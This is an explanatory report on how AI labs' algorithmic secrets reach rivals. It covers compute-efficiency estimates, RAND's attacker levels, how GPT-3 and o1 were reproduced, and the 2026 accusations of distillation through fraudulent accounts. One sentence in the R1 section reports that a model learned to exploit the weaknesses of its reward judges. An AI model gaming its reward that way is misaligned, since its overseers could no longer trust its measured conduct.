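# How much of an AI lab's algorithmic progress leaks to rivals, and what that means for an international agreement

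## What algorithmic secrets are and how their leakage is measured

An algorithmic secret is a technique for building or running AI systems that its developer has not made public. Leading AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind once published much of their research but now withhold much of it, since better techniques produce a stronger system from the same hardware. How much of this knowledge still reaches rivals matters commercially. It is also starting to matter for diplomacy, because governments that agreed to limit AI development would probably do so by counting and monitoring chips, and a hidden project with good algorithms would need fewer of them.

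The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists algorithms, data and compute as the three inputs to AI progress. Compute means the hardware and supporting infrastructure that carry out the calculations. The report estimates that the compute used to train the most compute-hungry models grows about fivefold a year. Compute is expensive and bulky, and governments can track it, whereas one person can explain an algorithm to another in a conversation.

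### Advances, secrets and weights

RAND, an American policy research organisation, has published the fullest definition. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) defines an "algorithmic insight" as any new technique, method or piece of design know-how that materially improves an AI system. "Algorithmic advance" is a plainer term for the same thing, which either gets more capability from the same compute and data or gives a system a capability it lacked. An advance is a secret until its developer makes it public. The definition covers working implementations as well as ideas, so a lab's own training recipe counts even when textbooks explain the principle behind it.

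RAND sorts advances by the stage at which they help. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of it. The standard example of a pretraining advance is the transformer, the 2017 network design that lets a model weigh all the earlier words of a passage when it predicts the next one. Post-training makes the resulting text predictor usable. One post-training advance is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. In deployment, quantization stores a model's numbers at lower precision so that it runs faster and uses less memory. All three examples are public knowledge, and the subject is hard to study because no list includes the secrets that outsiders have not learned.

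Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are a different asset from algorithmic secrets. Thieves who take the weights file can run the model at once, while those who take an algorithmic advance get no working model but can apply the advance to every model they build afterwards, given enough compute, data and engineers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of RLHF, which would have let an adversary that learned it before publication make each of its own models much more useful. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also lists the security of weights and the security of algorithmic secrets as separate problems.

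A lab can confine model weights to a few guarded servers, but its algorithmic advances are spread across source code, design documents, chat messages and the memories of its staff. Large advances are somewhat protected by their size, since tens of thousands of lines of training code are harder to steal than a trick that takes two sentences to explain. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found no strong link between how valuable an advance is and how easy it is to guard. The core idea of the transformer, for example, is short enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

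### Effective compute and the pace of progress

Researchers measure an algorithmic advance by converting it into compute. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. If a lab's methods need a third of the compute that older methods needed for the same result, a run on 10,000 chips has the same effective compute as a run on 30,000 chips using the older methods. Everything that follows about leakage depends on this conversion, which is less reliable than it looks.

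The usual starting point is Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with scores on standard text-prediction tests, and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters N and the amount of training data D. They then let both quantities count for more as the years went by:

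$$N_{\text{eff}} = N\,e^{\alpha'(Y-Y_0)}, \qquad D_{\text{eff}} = D\,e^{\beta'(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here Y is the model's year, Y₀ is a reference year, and α′ and β′ are the yearly rates at which better algorithms increase effective parameters and effective data. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. The compute needed for a fixed score halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is an improvement of about 2.7-fold a year (1.8-fold to 6.3-fold), which most writers round to three. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s (an Nvidia AI chip) in 2022 and would need about 1,000 two years later.

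The threefold figure describes past progress, using data that end in 2023. The data cover only pretraining, so they leave out RLHF and everything else developers do to a model afterwards. The method cannot separate better algorithms from better data. The trend implies a 22,000-fold gain from 2014 to 2023, but no pair of models in the dataset shows this gain directly.

Later estimates are mostly higher and vary much more. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put 179 models on a single capability scale. They estimated the effect of extra compute from families of Meta's Llama models, which share a recipe but differ in size, and attributed the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Their central estimate was that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell sixfold each year, with a range from 1 to 50. For the models with the best algorithms at each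 date, it fell ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40. The choice of Llama family alone moves the sixfold estimate from fourfold (Llama 2) to twentyfold (Llama 3.1), and the researchers could not explain why.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. It includes post-training and fits a trend to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given level with the least training compute. Some of the estimated drop is probably an artefact. Developers may have tuned the later models to the tests, and reasoning models, which work through long chains of steps before they answer, save training compute partly by using more compute when they answer.

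At the low end, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combines four estimates into a rate of 0.92 log points a year, or about 2.5-fold. Half the weight goes to the falling price of running openly released models, which implies 3.2-fold a year after adjusting for cheaper hardware. The rest goes to the 2024 language-model figure, a similar figure for image recognition, and an experiment with older model designs that measures only the gains that don't depend on scale, about 1.1-fold. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

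These estimates measure different things. Tadepalli's concerns the cost of running a model, while MIRI's concerns the cost of training one. MIRI's is also a catch-up rate, which tracks how cheaply later developers reach a level that another developer has already reached. Copying the leader's methods lowers that cost as much as inventing them independently, so part of the measured progress may be leakage. Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded distilled models, which are trained on another model's outputs, and this removes some of the effect. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, most of the gain may come from better data, so "algorithmic progress" may be a misleading name. The same essay warns that looser statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

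Threefold a year is a fair estimate of algorithmic progress in pretraining up to 2023. Progress since then, including post-training, has probably been faster, but nobody knows how much faster to within a factor of several. Even the low figure is a problem for governments. *The Closing Window* (2026), which gives the range as 3-fold to 60-fold, points out that any limit on training compute has to keep falling to have the same effect, and that dangerous training runs would eventually fit on clusters too small to monitor.

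### Three meanings of "how much leaks"

The claim that most of a lab's secrets leak may refer to the number of advances that leak, their combined value, or how soon rivals get them. These measures can give very different answers.

Suppose a lab makes ten advances in a year. Nine are minor tricks that each make training 1.1 times as efficient, and the tenth is a new architecture that makes it 7 times as efficient. Efficiency gains multiply, so the nine tricks together give a factor of 1.1⁹, or about 2.4, and all ten advances give about 16.5. If the nine tricks leak but the architecture stays secret, 90% of the advances have leaked by count. The rival's effective compute has risen 2.4-fold and the lab's 16.5-fold, so the lab keeps a sevenfold lead.

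The leaked share puts a number on the value that escaped. It is the part of the lab's gain that the rival obtains, on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{leaked share} = \frac{\ln 2.4}{\ln 16.5} \approx 0.31$$

A logarithmic scale is the right one because it turns multiplied gains into sums, so each advance counts the same regardless of order. In the example, 90% of the advances leak, but 69% of the gain stays with the lab.

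Whether real progress looks like this depends on how concentrated it is, and the evidence conflicts. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the logarithmic gain it measured, at 2023 levels of compute, to the move to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that processes text one word at a time. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the same step brought about a sevenfold gain, but they measured a much larger total, so it made up only about 20% of nine years' gains. If a lab kept only the transformer secret and everything else leaked, the leaked share would be 28% by the first estimate and 80% by the second. The first estimate covers only the innovations the researchers tested, which inflates the share of the biggest. The second assumes smooth progress and may overstate the whole trend. Neither estimate shows how concentrated today's secrets are,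 and the transformer was never a secret, since its inventors published it in 2017. The value of an advance can also change with the size of the training run, so the same leak may help a large rival more than a small one.

Leakage delay is the time between a lab's first use of an advance and a rival's. It matters even if every advance eventually leaks. Suppose each one reaches the rival six months late. The leaked share of any given advance eventually reaches 100%, yet the lab always has six months of progress that the rival lacks. If algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by 2.7 a year, that is a constant lead of about 1.6 times. At 16-fold a year the lead is 4 times, and at 60-fold it is nearly 8 times. Any estimate of the value of secrecy therefore depends on the pace of progress, which is unsettled.

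### Leakage, independent discovery and publication

A rival can adopt an advance without any leak. The first lab may have published it deliberately, or the rival's researchers may have found it without information from the first lab (independent discovery). The distinction matters for policy because security measures can prevent only leaks. If competitors would have found a technique on their own within four months, perfect secrecy would delay them by at most four months. RAND's report uses "shelf life" for the time an advance stays valuable, and gives a range from weeks to years.

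Outsiders can rarely tell whether a lab got a method from a rival, from published research or through its own work. If two labs start using the same training method four months apart, an engineer may have changed employer, someone may have talked too freely at a party, both labs may have read the same university paper, or each may have solved the problem alone. In every case, the public sees only two improved models. Labs seldom disclose their methods, so outsiders often do not know that both labs use the same one, let alone when each began. A company that gained from a leak has an incentive to claim the result as its own work, and the company that lost the secret may never notice, because it still has the idea.

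Outsiders can also infer some advances from a product's behaviour, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the concept of reasoning models as one that is easy to spot. A rival that sees such a product learns that the approach works and is worth the money, even if it must still find the method itself. Strictly, this is a partial leak because the information came from the first lab, though no one stole anything and the lab could have prevented it only by keeping the product off the market.

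Publication also complicates the historical record. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues drew most of their data from around 200 papers, so the threefold rate describes a field that was sharing much of its work. It measures how fast shared methods improved but gives very little information about how far ahead any one lab's private methods were. Separating the two requires other approaches, such as the attempt in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) to divide gains into shared and proprietary ones.

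### Who is trying to get the secrets

A leakage estimate also depends on the assumed attacker, since a foreign intelligence service would get a larger share of a lab's secrets than a hobbyist would. RAND's 2024 report on protecting model weights introduced a scale for attackers and defences, which the 2026 report applies to algorithms. Operational capacity (OC) rates attackers by the people, time and money they put into a single operation. Security level (SL) rates defences by the attackers they should stop, so SL3 should stop an OC3 attacker.

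| Level | Attacker (OC) | People and time | Budget | What the matching defence (SL) should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 | Likely stop amateur attempts |
| 2 | Opportunistic professional | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Likely stop most such efforts |
| 3 | Crime syndicate, or an insider | Ten experienced people, several months | Up to $1 million | Likely stop syndicates or insiders |
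| 4 | Leading state cyber group, standard operation | 100 people, one year, state support | Up to $10 million | Likely stop most standard operations |
| 5 | Top state, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, state support | Up to $1 billion | Plausibly stop most top-priority operations |

The budgets can mislead at levels 3 and 4. At level 3, an insider has far less money than a crime syndicate but already has a badge and a login. RAND groups the two because a robust defence against either costs about the same. At level 4, the most capable states can mount more than 100 such operations a year, so a frontier lab should regard a $10 million campaign as routine for them. RAND's claims of protection are also weaker towards the top level: it says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of the operations it faces.

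RAND calls its defensive levels for algorithms insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, and each adds further measures to those that protect weights. The scale is a better guide to deliberate operations than to carelessness. The experts RAND consulted ranked human sources as the most serious threat. These include employees who reveal information in casual conversation, which an attacker can exploit with hardly any budget.

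## How rivals reproduced GPT-3 and OpenAI's first reasoning model

Rivals came close to OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, faster than they reproduced its earlier language model GPT-3, even though OpenAI had published how it built GPT-3 and kept o1's training method secret. OpenAI announced GPT-3 in May 2020, and Meta finished the first deliberate copy 23 months later. OpenAI released an early version of o1 in September 2024, and DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a model with scores close to o1's four months later. This suggests that secrecy is not the main thing that slows rivals down.

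### GPT-3 and the cost of a published method

GPT-3 owed its abilities mostly to scale. OpenAI kept the general design of GPT-2 and made the model more than 100 times as large, with 175 billion parameters. In January 2020, OpenAI researchers had published scaling laws for language models. The GPT-3 paper, published four months later, gave the network design and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that developers choose before training. OpenAI withheld the weights, the training code and the dataset. Outsiders could use the model only through an API, which let their software send it text and receive replies.

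Ben Cottier's 2022 study for Rethink Priorities, *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, traced how rivals followed GPT-3. Cottier looked for "GPT-3-like" models, which he defined as text predictors trained with at least 10²³ arithmetic operations, about a third of GPT-3's total. By September 2022 he had found 13, including GPT-3 itself. He was 85% confident that every one came from an AI company with more than $10 million in capital, or from a partnership that included one.

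DeepMind, then Google's sister lab, was the first to catch up with GPT-3. It finished training Gopher, a better model, in December 2020, seven months after the GPT-3 paper, but did not publish it for another year. The Korean internet company Naver announced the first publicly known rival, a Korean-language model called HyperClova, in May 2021. AI21 Labs in Israel and the Chinese companies Inspur and Baidu announced models of similar size later that year, and Google's much stronger PaLM appeared in April 2022. These developers all changed the size, language or training method instead of copying GPT-3 exactly, since a company gains more prestige and customers from an improvement than from a duplicate.

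Cottier knew of only two groups that set out to replicate GPT-3 itself. EleutherAI, a volunteer research collective, produced only a much smaller and weaker model, GPT-NeoX-20B, in February 2022. Meta appeared to succeed three months later with OPT-175B, which was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average over 14 tests. But in January 2023 Cottier added a note that OPT-175B was very likely much less capable than GPT-3 overall, so 23 months may understate how long a true match took.

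| | GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | OPT-175B (Meta, 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute cost of the final training run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
| Total compute cost, with experiments and failed runs | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of project | 92 days | 78 days |

The figures are Cottier's estimates, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets. Meta's project lasted 78 days, so about 20 of the 23 months passed before it began. Meta's final training run cost a seventh of what OpenAI had paid, mainly because Nvidia had released a better chip in the meantime.

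The study ranks access to compute as the biggest obstacle and engineering skill as the second. Rethink Priorities estimates that compute cost 16 times as much as salaries for a typical project (90% interval 3 to 81). Not knowing the algorithms held almost nobody back, because most of that knowledge had been published. Engineering skill was harder to get from a paper. A model of this size does not fit on one chip, so engineers have to split it across hundreds of chips and keep them all working in step. OpenAI did not release the software it had used to do this, but Nvidia's free Megatron-LM code and a 2021 paper on using it at scale later provided much of what was missing.

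Money can partly make up for missing skill. Cottier estimated that only the top three to seven labs could have replicated GPT-3 with a compute budget of about $2 million, since they could expect to get the run right almost at once. With $10 million, four people with two years of relevant experience between them could have paid for their mistakes. EleutherAI had neither budget and depended on chips lent by CoreWeave, a cloud company, during a shortage. The project's main contributor estimated a 40–50% chance that his team had the skill to train a full-sized model, but the team never got enough chips to find out.

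Finding good hyperparameters normally takes many trial runs. Cottier estimated that OpenAI's disclosure of its hyperparameters saved a replicator about 8% of its total compute (90% interval 1% to 20%), a gain of only 1.09 times in effective compute. He thought that publishing the training code as well would have saved Meta two weeks and EleutherAI two months.

DeepMind and Google, by contrast, already had the chips and the engineers. According to Rethink Priorities, they were slower because they lacked insight into how useful such models would be and how predictably size improved them. DeepMind had started scaling up its language models in late 2019, and one of its researchers, Geoffrey Irving, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Google had paid less attention to scaling and took an estimated 18 months to surpass GPT-3.

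In some places, publicity after the paper's release also contributed to this push. For six weeks after publication, Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their eventual peak. They rose sharply in mid-July 2020, when early users of the API began posting examples of the model writing working code. Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the factors that helped rivals, ahead of donated compute and free software. His best guess is that GPT-3 brought forward the work at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He could not tell how much of this came from the paper, the excitement about the API or inside knowledge.

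### What outsiders could learn from o1

OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 described the approach in a few sentences. The company had used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good attempts, to teach o1 to work through problems in a "chain of thought", text that it writes before its answer. Accuracy improved with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, while OpenAI's previous flagship, GPT-4o, solved 12%.

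OpenAI did not disclose the training algorithm, the training problems, the model's size or how it decided which attempts to reward. It also showed users only a summary of the model's chain of thought, citing competitive advantage as one reason. The raw chain of thought would have been excellent training material for an imitator.

The product still gave useful hints. OpenAI billed API customers for the hidden reasoning, so customers could see how much more text o1 produced on hard questions than on easy ones. The announcement included a few complete chains of thought, in which the model tried an approach, noticed an error and started again. The largest gains were in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check whether an answer is right. RAND seems right here that rivals can easily spot the concept of a reasoning model, and an experienced researcher could probably have guessed that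 OpenAI rewarded correct answers.

But rivals could guess wrong about at least two design choices. A developer can reward each step of the reasoning or only the final answer, and the model can explore many branches of a solution or write one long text. Research that OpenAI published in 2023 favoured grading individual steps. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that it had tried step-by-step grading and a branching search, and that neither had worked well at scale.

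### How DeepSeek trained R1

The method that worked is simpler. DeepSeek published it on 20 January 2025 along with the model's weights, and a revised version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), describes it in more detail. DeepSeek first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, and used what it learned to build the public model, R1.

Both started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a large model that had only been pretrained. DeepSeek gave it problems in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and had it make 16 attempts at each, writing out its reasoning and then its answer. A program checked each attempt, for example by comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution or by running code against tests. DeepSeek rewarded attempts for being correct and for keeping the reasoning and answer in the right format, but did not grade the reasoning itself.

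DeepSeek turned these rewards into a training signal with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). It scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Here rᵢ is the reward for attempt i, and Aᵢ is its advantage, the number of standard deviations by which rᵢ exceeds the group's average. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write texts like the correct ones and less likely to write texts like the wrong ones. An older algorithm, PPO, needs a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the rewards. GRPO doesn't need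 this second model, which saves memory and compute.

If all 16 attempts fail, the advantages are all zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore depends on a base model that already solves hard problems occasionally, and reinforcement learning makes these successes more frequent.

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, making 16 attempts at each of 32 problems per step, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer even though length wasn't rewarded, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to about 65,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and both the scores and the length of the answers jumped.

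R1-Zero was hard to read, often mixed English with Chinese, and was poor at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek fixed these faults in four stages:

1. It collected a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions. Human annotators and DeepSeek's own chat model rewrote them in a clearer style, and DeepSeek trained the base model to imitate them (supervised training).
2. It ran reinforcement learning on checkable problems again, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
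3. It had the resulting model generate many answers, kept the best, mixed them with material on other tasks and did a second round of supervised training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that its writers have since updated, puts this set at about 800,000 examples.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers, as judged by separate models that DeepSeek had trained for the purpose. It limited this kind of reward to the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because with more steps the model learned to exploit the judges' weaknesses.

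| Test | R1-Zero | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics), % | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), % | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces (competitive programming), rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions), % | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

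The supervised examples in stage 1 made R1 better at following instructions but worse at mathematics, and its mathematics recovered only after more reinforcement learning. The finished model was barely better at mathematics than R1-Zero. In the January version of the paper, DeepSeek reported scores of 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for o1 on the same AIME test.

### Why DeepSeek needed only four months

The gap between the releases of o1 and R1 is only a rough measure of how long the secret lasted. The early version of o1 came out on 12 September 2024, a little over four months before R1. The full o1 followed on 5 December, less than seven weeks before R1, and DeepSeek had already previewed its reasoning model on 20 November. But leakage delay runs from a lab's first use of an advance, and OpenAI had been working on reasoning for much longer. Reuters reported in November 2023 that the company had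 a project, Q*, that could solve school-level mathematics problems. If Q* was an early form of o1, the delay was at least 14 months.

The delay for GPT-3 should also be counted from the end of training. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that OpenAI finished training it seven months before the paper appeared, which makes the delay to Gopher about 14 months as well. Both figures are rough, so the similarity is probably a coincidence. Still, much of the apparent speed with which rivals reproduced o1 comes from counting only the time after OpenAI revealed it.

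DeepSeek may have been fast because it was already on the way to the same discovery. It had published GRPO in February 2024, seven months before o1. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. This is strong evidence, since he knew OpenAI's method and had a commercial reason to play down a rival's achievement. The contribution statement in *DeepSeek-R1* names the employees who proposed GRPO, introduced rule-based rewards for mathematics and showed that rewarding outcomes produces long reasoning. It gives no dates, so it does not show whether the last of these findings came before or after o1's release in September 2024.

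DeepSeek may also have learned from the release of o1 that the approach was worth pursuing. In its January paper, DeepSeek credited OpenAI with being first to improve models by lengthening their chains of thought. A lab that knew this worked had good reason to let its own model write very long answers and to keep paying for thousands of training steps. Other developers released reasoning models around the same time: Alibaba in November 2024, Google in December, and Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, on the same day as R1. The close timing could mean that the whole field was near the discovery, but it fits better with a common signal, most obviously o1.

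Rumours had been circulating well before that. In July 2024 Reuters reported on an OpenAI reasoning project called Strawberry, which one of its sources compared to a published Stanford method in which a model learns from its own successful reasoning. Whether DeepSeek's researchers heard anything more specific from OpenAI staff is unknown, and such conversations rarely leave a trace. The rumours alone don't seem to have been enough for rivals to reproduce o1. No rival brought out a comparable model in the ten months between the first report on Q* and the release of o1, whereas DeepSeek's preview came ten weeks after the release. DeepSeek's failed attempts at step-by-step grading and branching search also suggest that nobody had told it how o1 was made.

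Copying was the explanation that attracted the most attention. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, a practice called distillation that became a much larger dispute in 2026. The evidence in this case is mixed and depends on which outputs are meant. DeepSeek could not have trained directly on o1's raw reasoning, because OpenAI did not show it to users, but DeepSeek could have used the summaries and final answers. R1-Zero's training had no supervised stage, and the reasoning examples for R1 came from R1-Zero.

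In the revised paper, Guo and colleagues say they pretrained the base model on web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text. They acknowledge, however, that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which the base model may have learned indirectly. DeepSeek gives July 2024 as the cutoff for this data, so the answers would have come from models older than o1 and could not have taught the base model o1's style of reasoning. They may still have made it better at mathematics, which matters because GRPO works only if the base model sometimes succeeds.

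*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper in September 2025. During the review, DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, told *Nature* that he could not be completely sure of this, but that other labs' attempts to repeat the work suggested the recipe was good enough without such copying. Those attempts are the best evidence available because they do not rely on DeepSeek's word. They suggest that the method works without o1's outputs, but they do not establish whether DeepSeek used them.

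The evidence best supports the explanation that the rival lab already had most of what it needed and learned from o1 which approach to pursue. Copying o1's reasoning is the least likely of the four explanations. Rumours may have helped, but nobody outside the two companies can say how much.

### The compute behind each advance

The two cases also differ in how much compute a rival needed. To use GPT-3's central advance, a rival had to train an enormous model from scratch, and reading the paper did not make that affordable. The advance behind o1 could be added to a model that a lab already had. DeepSeek reported spending $294,000 on the extra training for R1 and about $5.6 million on the final pretraining run of V3, the model underneath. Neither figure includes salaries, earlier experiments or the purchase of the chips. By these figures, the compute for the secret part of the work cost about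 a twentieth as much as the compute for the part that rivals already knew how to do.

DeepSeek could therefore move quickly in late 2024 because it had already done the slow part, pretraining a strong base model. That model, V3, has 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek had pretrained it on 14.8 trillion tokens using skills that had been scarce in 2020. Guo and colleagues list sufficient compute for reinforcement learning as a requirement of their method, along with hard problems and a reliable way to check the answers. Even if the R1 paper had existed in 2022, EleutherAI's volunteers would have had no base model strong enough to try the method on.

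## Copying through the product: the distillation campaigns disclosed in 2026

When OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in January 2025, there was little public evidence. In 2026 American companies published far more, including request counts and the names of the rivals they held responsible. A rival can distill a model using only what the product shows its customers, so even a lab with perfectly secure offices and servers could lose something this way.

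### What distillation transfers

Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she traces distillation to Google researchers who developed it in 2015 for image and speech recognition. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, as Google does with its Gemini Flash series.

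Customers normally see a model's text but not the probabilities behind it. A copier therefore sends many prompts, collects the answers, and trains its own model (the student) to make the stronger model's (the teacher's) answers more likely. In symbols, it minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T(\cdot|x)}\left[-\ln p_S(y|x)\right] = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[H(p_T) + \mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,p_S)\right]$$

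q is the mix of prompts x that the copier chooses, and p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to an answer y. H measures how varied the teacher's answers are. The copier cannot change this, so training shrinks only the KL term, which measures how much the student's behaviour differs from the teacher's on those prompts.

Nothing in the formula describes how the teacher was trained. Suppose two labs build models that give identical answers, but one lab used a secret method that cut its training compute by two-thirds. A copier gets the same data from either model, so it learns nothing about the method.

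Anthropic says in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) that reasoning ability copied from a stronger model can improve a student model even on subjects the chosen prompts didn't cover. In the company's own research, a distilled model could help people reach dangerous capabilities in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contained little about either. Anthropic gave no figures, so the size of this effect is unclear.

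The outputs also contain clues about how the model was trained. A full chain of thought shows how long a model works on a problem and when it checks its work, which hints at what its developer rewarded. It does not show the training algorithm, the network design or the experiments that failed. For example, OpenAI published a few full chains of thought from o1, but rivals still had to guess how it was rewarded.

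Copiers can use the teacher model to grade answers as well as to generate them. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude, Anthropic's family of models, grade answers against written criteria, and that these grades could serve as rewards for reinforcement learning. The copier still needs its own base model, compute and training method. Toner classes distillation mainly under training data, separate from weights, algorithms and hardware, and says it cannot be used to steal a whole model.

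### What the American companies reported

Anthropic made the first detailed accusation on 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had run more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. The campaigns focused on coding, using software tools and reasoning over long tasks.

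Anthropic said it had identified the three companies with high confidence from IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, what other firms had seen on their own systems. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. The announcement describes this evidence but omits the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

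Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. A rival can therefore start copying a model's visible behaviour within a day of release, though it still has to train on the answers. The full leakage delay is longer, because labs use models internally before they sell them.

In September Anthropic named seven Chinese companies and gave much larger figures.

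| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million (May–July) |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million (May–July) |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |
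| SenseTime | – | No figure |

DeepSeek's July traffic averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day, almost six times its whole February total. Alibaba's exchanges number nearly 190 times the roughly 800,000 examples in R1's main supervised training set. But not every exchange became a training example. Anthropic says Moonshot secretly used Claude to answer some of its own customers and saved at least some of the results. It also says Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, so Anthropic's traffic records may miss much of what SenseTime obtained.

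OpenAI had written to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 12 February. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, the letter accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs and described a shift from simply extracting chains of thought to combining synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and reinforcement learning. Google published an account of distillation attempts the same month, and Toner says that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all detected such attempts by Chinese firms.

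The accused companies have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to Fox News when it published *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* in February. Moonshot has since rejected the accusations several times and attributes its models' gains to a redesigned architecture, according to cash.ch's *US-Embargo wirft China bei KI-Entwicklung offenbar zurück*.

Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation was a standard technique. They were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (The Straits Times). By September China had publicly rejected the claims and threatened "countermeasures", according to *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

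### How much of China's progress distillation explains

Toner told the senators on 22 April that there was strong evidence of Chinese distillation and that it clearly helped. But she thought it was probably not the main reason Chinese companies follow American ones so quickly, and said other factors were "at least as important". One is that Chinese researchers are inventive, and she warned against policy that assumes they only steal. Others are illegitimate, such as hacking and employees who take secrets with them. She also said that public information does not show how significant distillation is.

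Andrew Lohn, who leads a CSET team on AI and cybersecurity, testified eight days later to a commission that advises Congress on China. *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn 2026) treats distillation as one of several means of acquisition, alongside recruiting researchers and smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips. Lohn put Chinese models about half a year behind the American leaders but did not estimate how much copying had narrowed the gap. He also doubted that the two countries had the same goal, since American companies want the most capable system at any cost, whereas Chinese companies want wide use of cheap models that are good enough, a goal that distillation suits well.

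Five months later, three American security agencies took the opposite view. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. The agencies may have intelligence they cannot publish, but their published argument rests on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, which show how much the companies wanted the data, not how much it improved their models.

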